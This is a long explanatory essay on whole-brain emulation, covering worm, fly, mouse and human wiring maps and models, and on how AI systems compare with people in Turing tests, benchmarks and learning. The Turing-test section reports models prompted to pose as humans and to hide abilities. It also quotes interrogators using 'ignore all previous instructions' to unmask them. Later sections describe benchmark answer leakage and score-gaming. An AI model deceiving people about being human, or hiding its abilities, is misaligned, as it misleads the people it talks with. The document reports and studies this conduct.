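A lack of measurements has held back attempts to copy nervous systems more than slow computers have. Neuroscientists have therefore started with small animals such as worms and flies, which have so few neurons that researchers can map them all and then check a model of the brain against the living animal.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Researchers record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring after death, then build a computer model from both and test it.

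Recordings of neurons help set the numbers in a model, such as how strongly one neuron affects another, and are also used to check the model's behavior. Since 2008, the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once has grown from a few hundred to several thousand. Microscopes can record far more in animals whose neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium flows into an active cell. They can cover nearly the whole brain of a young zebrafish, or about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike. Proteins that respond to voltage show single spikes, in tens of thousands of neurons so far. No method yet captures single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

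Mapping the wiring of an animal's brain destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, such as two neurons merged into one. Because the brain is destroyed, researchers who want both the activity and the wiring of the same animal have to record the activity first. Datasets that contain both are exceptionally rare.

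In the third step, modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses and adjust the unknown values until the model fits the recordings. They can then test whether the model predicts recordings they did not use for fitting, or connect it to a simulated body and compare the resulting behaviour with the animal's.

Recordings alone often can't show how strongly one neuron drives another. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and C fires whenever they do. A alone might drive C, or B alone might, or both might contribute equally, and the recording would look the same. Models of these three cases would behave differently if B died. To choose between them, an experimenter has to switch A or B on or off separately, which optogenetics allows by making selected neurons respond to light.

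### The worm with 302 neurons

Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Mapping its 302 neurons cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. Forty years later, the best models still reproduce only particular behaviours. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) cites BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of one of the worm's sensorimotor circuits to a simulated body and surroundings.

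Part of the explanation is that the map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they connect or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Depending on these unknown properties, the same wiring can produce many different patterns of activity. Most of the worm's neurons also signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so modellers can't just use a standard model of a spiking neuron. The worm also uses signals that no wiring diagram contains, including small proteins that drift from one neuron to others it doesn't touch. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, note that measurements of how signals spread through the worm differed from what its anatomy predicts.

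Biologists finished mapping the connections between the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but they couldn't stimulate the neurons one at a time and watch all the others until much later. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to do this systematically for the whole nervous system. The failure to copy the worm so far is therefore good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough, but it doesn't show that a copy would fail with the rest of the data. A sceptic could still reasonably doubt that anyone will copy 86 billion neurons when forty years haven't been enough for 302. That doubt would be much stronger if those experiments succeeded and the resulting model still didn't behave like a worm.

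### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but models of it have done better in some ways. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a whole adult female brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

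They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and gave every neuron in the brain the same settings. In this version an incoming spike does not change the voltage *v* directly. It changes a second quantity *g*, which pushes *v* up or down and fades within a few milliseconds:

20 ms · d*v*/d*t* = −52 mV − *v* + *g*

5 ms · d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. When a spike arrives from another neuron, *g* changes by

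±0.275 mV × the number of synapses between the two.

The sign depends on the transmitter, the chemical that the sending neuron releases. Machine learning predicts the transmitter from the microscope images. GABA and glutamate count as inhibitory, so they lower *v*, and the others count as excitatory.

Because *g* fades so quickly, *v* rises by only about 16% of the jump in *g*. Under these equations, one spike can fire a resting neuron only through a connection of at least about 160 synapses; through weaker connections, several spikes have to arrive close together. Nobody measured the strength of any synapse for this model, which assumes that two connections with the same number of synapses are equally strong.

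The model can nevertheless simulate how a taste leads to a movement. When a hungry fly touches something sweet, it extends its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds. A motor neuron called MN9 drives one of the muscles that do this. When Shiu's team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, the activity passed through several layers of other neurons to MN9. MN9 fired 67 times a second when the input was 100 spikes a second, and 93 times a second when it was 200. The model also showed which neurons lay on the route and predicted which of them would extend the proboscis if activated without sugar.

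The team checked such predictions in live flies, partly with optogenetics. According to *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding the optogenetic tests. This is a good result for a model in which every neuron is the same. But it covers only two behaviours, starting to feed and cleaning the antennae, and in both a fairly short chain of neurons leads from a sense organ to a muscle.

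### Eon's simulated fly

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu leads engineering, released a video of a simulated fly. It walked towards food, stopped to clean dust from its antennae, walked on and ate. Eon called this a brain upload. In its announcement, reposted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the company claimed that the 2024 model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but Троицкий вариант found no such figure in the paper.

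Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as a combination of published parts, which have very different origins.

| Part of the simulated fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Measured in one female fly |
| Which synapses excite and which inhibit | Predicted from images by machine learning |
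| How a neuron responds to its inputs | One set of values for the whole brain |
| Vision | A network with measured wiring and trained settings; it hardly affects what the fly does |
| Which brain signals steer, set speed, start cleaning or start feeding | A few neurons that engineers picked because of their known roles in live flies |
| How far each signal changes the movement | Chosen by hand |
| The leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
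| The body | 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |

Eon compares its method to driving. Somebody who knows the positions of a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a good deal about where the car will go without simulating the engine. The brain model operates the equivalent of these controls, and trained controllers turn its signals into movements of the six legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain, and Eon used only a few of them.

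The video is therefore much better evidence about feeding than about walking. The route from sugar to MN9 comes from the map, and experiments on live flies support it. The leg coordination, which makes the fly look alive, doesn't come from the map at all. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu conceded to the same publication that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". By mid-October 2026 Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper about it.

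The biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington had been working since December 2025 on something close to what Turaga described, and they posted it within three weeks of the video. In *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint whose first version *eLife* has published with its reviews, they connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fly. Sensory signals from the fly's body went into the worm's neurons, and a small artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs learned to imitate a fly's gait. The simulated fly body walked well, even though the combination made no biological sense, since a worm has no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

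The sphinx shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain when part of the system has learned to walk. The fly's wiring can still help, though. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained several networks to walk and fly in a simulated body. One had the fly's measured wiring, and another had the same number of connections at each neuron but shuffled which neurons they linked. In the sharpest turns, the network with real wiring was off course by 8.3 degrees on average and the shuffled one by 13.6. But the shuffled network could walk too, so a video of either would have looked like a success.

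### Maps that include the nerve cord

Eon's fly needed trained controllers for its legs partly because the 2024 map covered only the brain, and an insect's leg circuits are in its nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord. The neurobiologist Rachel Wilson told The Transmitter that earlier maps were "kind of a brain in a vat". She helped to lead the mapping of both the brain and the cord of a second female fly, in a map known as BANC. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that on 3 September 2026 another group published a map of a male's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. Greg Jefferis, who co-led that project, told Janelia, the American research campus that did much of the work, that the new map "lets us get from eyes to legs in one go".

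Modellers can now test what the wiring does without any training. Minnick and colleagues built BANC into a network of 172,433 neurons and kept all the settings of the 2024 model. They wrote down what would count as success, then tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists know from live flies. A pathway passed only if it worked in the real wiring and stopped working when they shuffled each neuron's partners.

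Seven pathways passed outright. For example, sugar activated MN9 and bitter tastes suppressed it, as they do in a fly. Four pathways failed, and four worked only with an addition or a caveat. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input.

The test results that counted as passes are less impressive in detail. MN9 fired only about twice a second when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, whereas in the 2024 model it fired 93 times a second. A neuron called DNa02 makes a live fly turn towards the side where it is active. This model passed the DNa02 test because the neuron drove the legs on the correct side more strongly, but that turned the simulated body the wrong way.

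The model partly failed to reproduce the fly's escape jump. When something looms towards a fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump. In the model, the looming detectors activated the giant fibre well, but the signal didn't reach the jump muscle's motor neuron because the map has only 13 synapses between the two neurons. In a live fly, a gap junction, a direct electrical link between two cells, carries much of this signal, but the map leaves it out. When Minnick and colleagues added the equivalent of 208 synapses on each side by hand, the motor neuron fired every time the giant fibre did.

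### Whether the wiring found the food

Minnick and colleagues also put their network into a simulated body and let it search for 32 odour sources behind walls. It reached 95% of them, compared with 18% when its wiring was shuffled and about 7% for a random walk. They concluded that navigation needs the measured wiring.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, tested that conclusion by rebuilding the experiment. In the original, two fixed rules linked the brain to the body, and the rule for odours slows the legs on the side where the smell is stronger by a factor of

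1 − 0.8 |*e*| *v*.

Here *e* is the difference in odour between left and right. The network supplies *v*, a single number for how much it favours approaching the smell over avoiding it. If *e* is 0.5 and *v* is 1, the legs on the stronger side slow to 60% of their speed and the fly curves towards the food. If *v* is 0, the rule leaves the legs' speed unchanged.

| Rebuilt experiment on the BANC fly | Sources reached, out of 32 |
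|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 |
| Real wiring, odour rule switched off | 1.9 |
| Random walk | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, *v* fixed at 1 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, *v* fixed at 1 | 22.9 |
| Smell and memory centre removed, *v* fixed at 1 | 24.8 |

So the navigation came from the rule. The real wiring did better than the shuffled wiring because it happened to produce a larger *v*. When *v* was the same for every simulated fly, one without the relevant part of its brain did at least as well as an intact one. The rebuild had to fill gaps in the published description and didn't fully match the original score, but the comparison within it is hard to explain any other way. The comparison also weakens another of Minnick and colleagues' results, in which simulated learning made the fly avoid a smell it used to approach, because a change in the sign of *v* would make the rule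 turn the fly away.

Muñoz Arias also ran the male and female maps himself, with simulated muscles or motors between the motor neurons and the joints. In both flies, sugar made the proboscis extend in all five runs. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons resisted the push, and they still did so in 39 of 40 arrangements after he replaced the muscles with springs, electric motors or mixtures of these. This bears on the body condition because it suggests that a copied nervous system can operate some artificial bodies without retraining. The wiring didn't produce more complicated behaviours. It never held the body upright or coordinated the six legs, and in free flight the fly tipped over within a third of a second. Engineered controllers had to do these jobs, although signals from the brain model could direct the controllers.

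He compared each result with the results of several kinds of shuffling. Feeding continued when he swapped neurons' partners only within the same cell type, but nearly stopped when he shuffled the numbers of synapses. A copy of this reflex may therefore not need the exact partners of every neuron, which would make copying easier, but it does seem to need the approximate strength of each connection.

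Muñoz Arias cites a related preprint by F. J. Aldunate Rodríguez, *Embodied whole-CNS emulation of Drosophila melanogaster*, which lists behaviours that do and don't emerge from the male map. "The cyborg fly" is a preprint by one person, so further tests will matter. It often compares the real wiring with only five shuffled versions, and each of these comparisons has a one in three chance of looking significant by luck. The results for feeding and the leg reflex are more secure because they appear in both flies.

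Walking shows how much such findings depend on the choice of neuron model. Another team had simulated the nerve cord and cut it down to 148 neurons that still produced a stepping rhythm. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, confirmed in the same simulator that these neurons were enough and that removing any one of three particular cells stopped the rhythm. But that simulator treats a neuron's firing rate as a smooth quantity. When Muñoz Arias ran the leg circuits with spiking neurons, at most 5% of 4,320 runs showed any rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues say that their findings describe a simulator, not an animal. The same caution applies to the fly that can't walk, since its failure may come from its simple model neurons rather than its wiring.

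### What a wiring map leaves out

Synaptic strength is the most obvious omission. Modellers use the number of synapses instead, but even that number is uncertain. Minnick and colleagues counted 35.7 million synapses in BANC, and Muñoz Arias counted 41.8 million in the same fly. The male map has 124 million synapses for about the same number of neurons, so Muñoz Arias had to make each synapse a third weaker to keep the network's responses selective.

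Wrong connection strengths can make a whole network malfunction. In a live fly, a smell activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells, and different smells activate different cells. In Minnick and colleagues' network, each of two test smells activated 68% of them, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. Once started, the activity continued even without a smell. Reducing the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its assumed strength brought the response close to the normal range. The model also had a neuron exciting the Kenyon cells that inhibits them in real flies, because the software had misidentified its transmitter.

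Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. Троицкий вариант describes Eve Marder's work on a small cluster of lobster neurons, which showed that one fixed circuit can produce quite different rhythms depending on which modulators reach it. Hunger, sleep and sexual arousal work partly this way. A fly that has just eaten may ignore sugar, but Eon acknowledges that its model largely lacks such internal states.

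A map also shows synapses at only one moment, so modellers have to use other experiments to get the rules for how synapses change with experience, which is called plasticity.

Some of these gaps can be filled without measuring every synapse. For another 2024 model, of the fly's visual system, researchers kept the measured wiring fixed and trained the remaining parameters until the network could detect motion. Its predictions of how real visual neurons respond agreed with about 25 independent studies whose data the researchers hadn't used. This method works when somebody knows what a circuit is for, but nobody could define the task of a whole human cortex as clearly as motion detection.

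### Mouse and human brains

The first large attempts to model a mammal's brain began without complete wiring maps. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2015 his team published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The team measured a sample of cells and connections and used statistics to estimate where the other synapses were. The simulation showed realistic patterns of activity, but it had no body and produced none of a rat's behaviour. The project ended in 2024.

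Markram also led the early years of the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €607 million, of which the European Union paid some €406 million. It originally aimed to simulate a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow scope, and after a change of leadership it concentrated on shared data, software and computing for brain research. It produced useful tools but no working copy of a brain. Nobody then had the data to make one, so the failure is little evidence of whether a copy is possible.

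Researchers now have detailed maps of small pieces of mouse and human brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with some 84,000 neurons and 500 million synapses. That is around 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The team had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the dataset is one of the few that include both activity and wiring. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. The sample is roughly a millionth of a human brain, and its images fill 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would fill well over a billion terabytes.

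The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the mouse's 70 million or so neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost today would be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and more branched, and people need longer to correct the software's tracing. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require cutting the cost to about one cent per neuron.

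Two newer methods may help researchers map nervous systems. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it also lets researchers label molecules that don't show up in electron microscopy. Barcoding gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that software can match separated pieces of the same cell.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that even when maps of large brains become feasible, nobody will be able to record most of their neurons individually for the foreseeable future. Modellers would then have to work out what each synapse does from its structure and molecules. The researchers recommend learning how to do this in worms, young zebrafish and flies, where modellers can check the answers. One reason for hope is that larger synapses tend to be stronger, and their size is visible in the images.

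Existing models of the human brain avoid the problem by being less specific. Bossard and colleagues describe simulations of a hemisphere with millions of neurons and billions of synapses. The long-distance connections come from brain scans that show bundles of fibres. These simulations can represent a typical hemisphere, but not a particular person's memories.

A human is harder to copy than a fly, and not only because the human brain is larger. Fly models have succeeded mainly with behaviour that needs little learning, such as extending the proboscis after tasting sugar. Much more of adult human behaviour depends on learning, which is stored at least partly in the strengths of synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably give a plausible but made-up answer, while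 a true emulation would remember the event or know that it couldn't. A brain model with the correct wiring but guessed synapse strengths might do no better than the language model.

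## How AI systems compare with people in conversation, thinking and learning

Nobody can yet copy a human brain, so the machines that come closest to doing what people do are AI systems trained largely on human writing. Researchers have compared these systems with people in conversation, on tests of separate mental abilities, on unfamiliar problems, and in their choices in psychology experiments. A high score on the ability tests or the unfamiliar problems is evidence that a system is human-level, but researchers have to look at its mistakes and how it learns to show that it is human-like.

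### Passing for a person

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 such games with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes. The program delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that the interrogator couldn't identify it by its speed. Jones and Bergen had already released these results in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

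Each language model received one of two prompts. The short prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, and some background such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| Machine | Prompt | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
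| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not run |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not run | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short | 38% | not run |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 36% | not run |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 21% | not run |

If interrogators could not tell a machine from a person, they would choose the machine as the human half the time. They would also do this if they guessed carelessly, but then they would have chosen ELIZA half the time too.

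The models still passed when the games lasted 15 minutes, which addresses the complaint that five minutes is too short. The median conversation in these longer games had 22 messages instead of 8. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5, whose 59% win rate was only marginally better than chance. All the interrogators in the longer games came from Prolific, so the students, who had been better at identifying the machines, didn't take part.

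Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but if they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have chosen it about half the time. An interrogator who always chose the partner that seemed *less* human would have been right 73% of the time, so people did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a partner fits the interrogator's idea of a person. They suggest that the human partners might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a slangy 19-year-old. The interrogators had no training and no reward for being right, and they might have done better after practice with feedback. The result shows that a model can fool ordinary strangers in a short text conversation, but not that it would fool an expert or a friend.

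Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they wrote something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". They also did well when they judged a partner to be human because it didn't know something that any AI would know. To pass, a model therefore has to hide some of its abilities. Turing expected this, and in his sample conversation the machine waits about thirty seconds and then gets an addition wrong.

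The persona prompt helped the models seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take. Jones and Bergen respond to objections about the prompt by arguing that every AI system needs some kind of instructions and that developers could train the persona into a model. This is a good defence of the claim that the models can imitate people, although a person needs no instructions to behave like one.

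Models do less well outside private text chats. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, listeners judged the best system to be human 37.8% of the time in English, compared with 86.7% for human speakers. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real group discussions from ones written by models and were right 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For comparison, *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier online game in which over 1.5 million players recognised 60% of the bots in two-minute, one-on-one text chats.

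### An uneven set of abilities

A conversation test is a poor measure of what a system can do because so few interrogators ask hard questions. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this directly by scoring ten abilities, each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
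| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

No well-educated adult has a mix of strengths and weaknesses like GPT-5's. It got full marks for calculus but scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes judging which of several shapes is a rotated view of the same object. It also scored zero for avoiding made-up answers and for a card-sorting test in which the player must work out an unstated rule by being told "right" or "wrong".

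The total depends heavily on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can earn points for speed even if it retains nothing from one session to the next. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

The choice of abilities matters as well. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 broad human abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure that does the reverse:

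*G* = ½ × (average score in the cognitive domains) + ½ × (score for sensing and moving).

Each domain scores 0, ½ or 1, so a system that can't sense or move gets at most ½ however well it thinks.

Another weakness is that no sample of people took the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the level of someone highly proficient in all ten areas. A college degree doesn't guarantee that, so many educated adults would presumably fall short too. They also let anyone grade the tests, and different graders could reach different totals.

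The scores are out of date, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to have replaced them. Their project website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and "A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution" still uses the 2025 figures. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4, working as an agent with tools, would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Newer models have improved most visibly at reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

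### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. The games need no language and hardly any knowledge. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as a common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

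People can solve every environment, although not every person solves them all. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes, *a*, with the number a capable human beginner takes, *h*. The score for a level depends on

(*h*/*a*)²,

so a system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A score near zero can therefore come from a system that finishes some levels very wastefully.

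When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that gives the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what information stays available to it.

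The lower figure is the right one for comparing models, because they all get the same help. The higher figure is better evidence about the performance target, because that target allows any method. Neither figure shows that Astra is human-like, since it did much better when engineers gave it a way to keep track of what it had tried, which people come up with for themselves. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

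### Whether the scores can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that machines will never have general intelligence, say that test scores like these mostly reflect what was in the training data, flaws in the tests, and companies' efforts to score well. Much of their evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which the best systems scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

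A model that has seen the answers scores too high, but many of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes scores too low. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set. If none of those could be solved without seeing the answers, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so a score of 80% is less meaningful than it seems and could be either too high or too low.

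Landgrebe and Smith also compare the scores above 70% on this test with about 23% for leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to avoid leaked answers. They admit that harder problems caused part of the drop. Their evidence on multiple-choice exams is more direct. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in a question, some commercial models could supply it, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such leaks in all cases. On a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best.

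Early gains on a test can also exaggerate how fast AI models are improving when the test leaves out questions they could already answer. According to the University of Sydney (2026), Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, excluded every question that leading models answered correctly. Scores therefore started near zero, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8%.

New or hidden problems avoid most of these faults. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with secret, constantly renewed data will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. So far the results have gone against this prediction. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six previously unpublished problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. ARC Prize also ran Astra on unpublished games.

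Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a new Olympiad problem still resembles old ones, and that companies can practise on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Both points are true, but human contestants also practise on old problems, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models failed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles grew large. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs. Few people could write out that many moves without a mistake, so the failure doesn't distinguish machines from humans very well.

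Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing about ordinary work. They blame AI-written code for outages and higher maintenance costs, but grant that language models are very effective programmers when people check the results carefully. Tests with clear answers and a fixed end leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The known faults in testing are a good reason to discount scores on old public tests, but they don't account for the results on new problems.

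### A model trained on human choices

None of these tests gives a system credit for making the same mistakes as a person. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built a model called Centaur to predict people's choices, including their mistakes, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and learns which pays better. The team then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

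They left Llama's own weights alone and added a small correction to its tables of weights:

new *W* = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. *B* can have eight columns and *A* eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This technique is called low-rank adaptation.

The team tested Centaur on participants whose choices were not in its training data. They scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur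 also predicted choices well when the team changed an experiment's story or added a third option.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts people's choices but deny that it explains them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave it a memory test on which people can repeat about seven digits, and it repeated 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an instruction to always give the same answer. A person would have done so, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices from the original experiment, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the recorded choices than on understanding the task.

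Binz's team found that, after training, Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing similar tasks better than Llama's did, even though Centaur was not trained on any scans. This is some evidence that Centaur and the brain share a structure, but two systems can carry the same information and use it differently. Centaur's ability to recall 256 digits is stronger evidence that the two work differently. People can hold only a few digits in memory because of how the brain stores them, and a model with the same mechanism would fail at the same point, so Centaur is a simulation, like the clock program that looks up the time.

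### What a child hears and what a model reads

Language models also learn from far more language than people do. An American child hears a few million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the child hears by 13.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child receives. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, and much of the text is transcribed speech or writing for children. The organisers then test the models on grammar and some understanding of meaning. One grammar test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the dogs bark" than to "the dogs barks". In the first year, the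 best entries beat models trained on trillions of words. So a model can learn English grammar from about as much language as a child gets, without built-in grammatical rules.

But the winners went over the same text many times, while a child hears most sentences once. In 2024 the organisers found that entries which used more computing scored higher, and from 2025 they limited training to ten passes through the text. Presenting easy text before hard text mostly made little difference, and none of the 2024 entries that added pictures beat the organisers' baseline models. The competition also leaves out much of what a 13-year-old can do with language, such as following an argument or telling a lie.

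LeCun argues that counting words is unfair to the machines, because a child also sees. By his estimate a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

A young child takes in about as much data through sight as there is in the text used to train a large language model. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk at close to the usual age, so sight can't explain how children learn language from trillions fewer words. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, along with 37,500 transcribed utterances. It matched words such as "ball" to the right one of four pictures 62% of the time. This shows that a general learning method can pick up some first words from a small part of one childhood, though a toddler learns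 far more.

Most of the gap in data is therefore still unexplained. The gap doesn't prevent a machine from reaching human performance when there is plenty of text to train on. But it is evidence that today's models don't develop the way people do, and it makes them weaker in areas where little has been written.

### Learning that lasts

A child also keeps what she learns, whereas a language model with fixed weights takes in new information only through its context, the text it can consider at one time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, stresses that a system can have an enormous context and no lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call using a long context in place of memory a "capability contortion". It takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails when a job builds up days or weeks of background.

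Products now work around this by saving notes and putting them back into the context later. Someone with severe amnesia could use a diary the same way to remember a colleague's name or a deadline, but it would not make her better at the violin. Notes store facts that can be put into words, while much of what people gain from experience is skill.

Engineers could let the weights change during use, but new learning tends to overwrite old. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two. It lost the first set of sums as it learned the second. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights store many things at once. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces the damage but requires more training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a separate module that keeps adjusting a small correction to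 the weights, like the one Binz's team added to Llama. Such a module would protect the original weights, but it would still need a way to select what to retain and to prevent one lesson from interfering with another.

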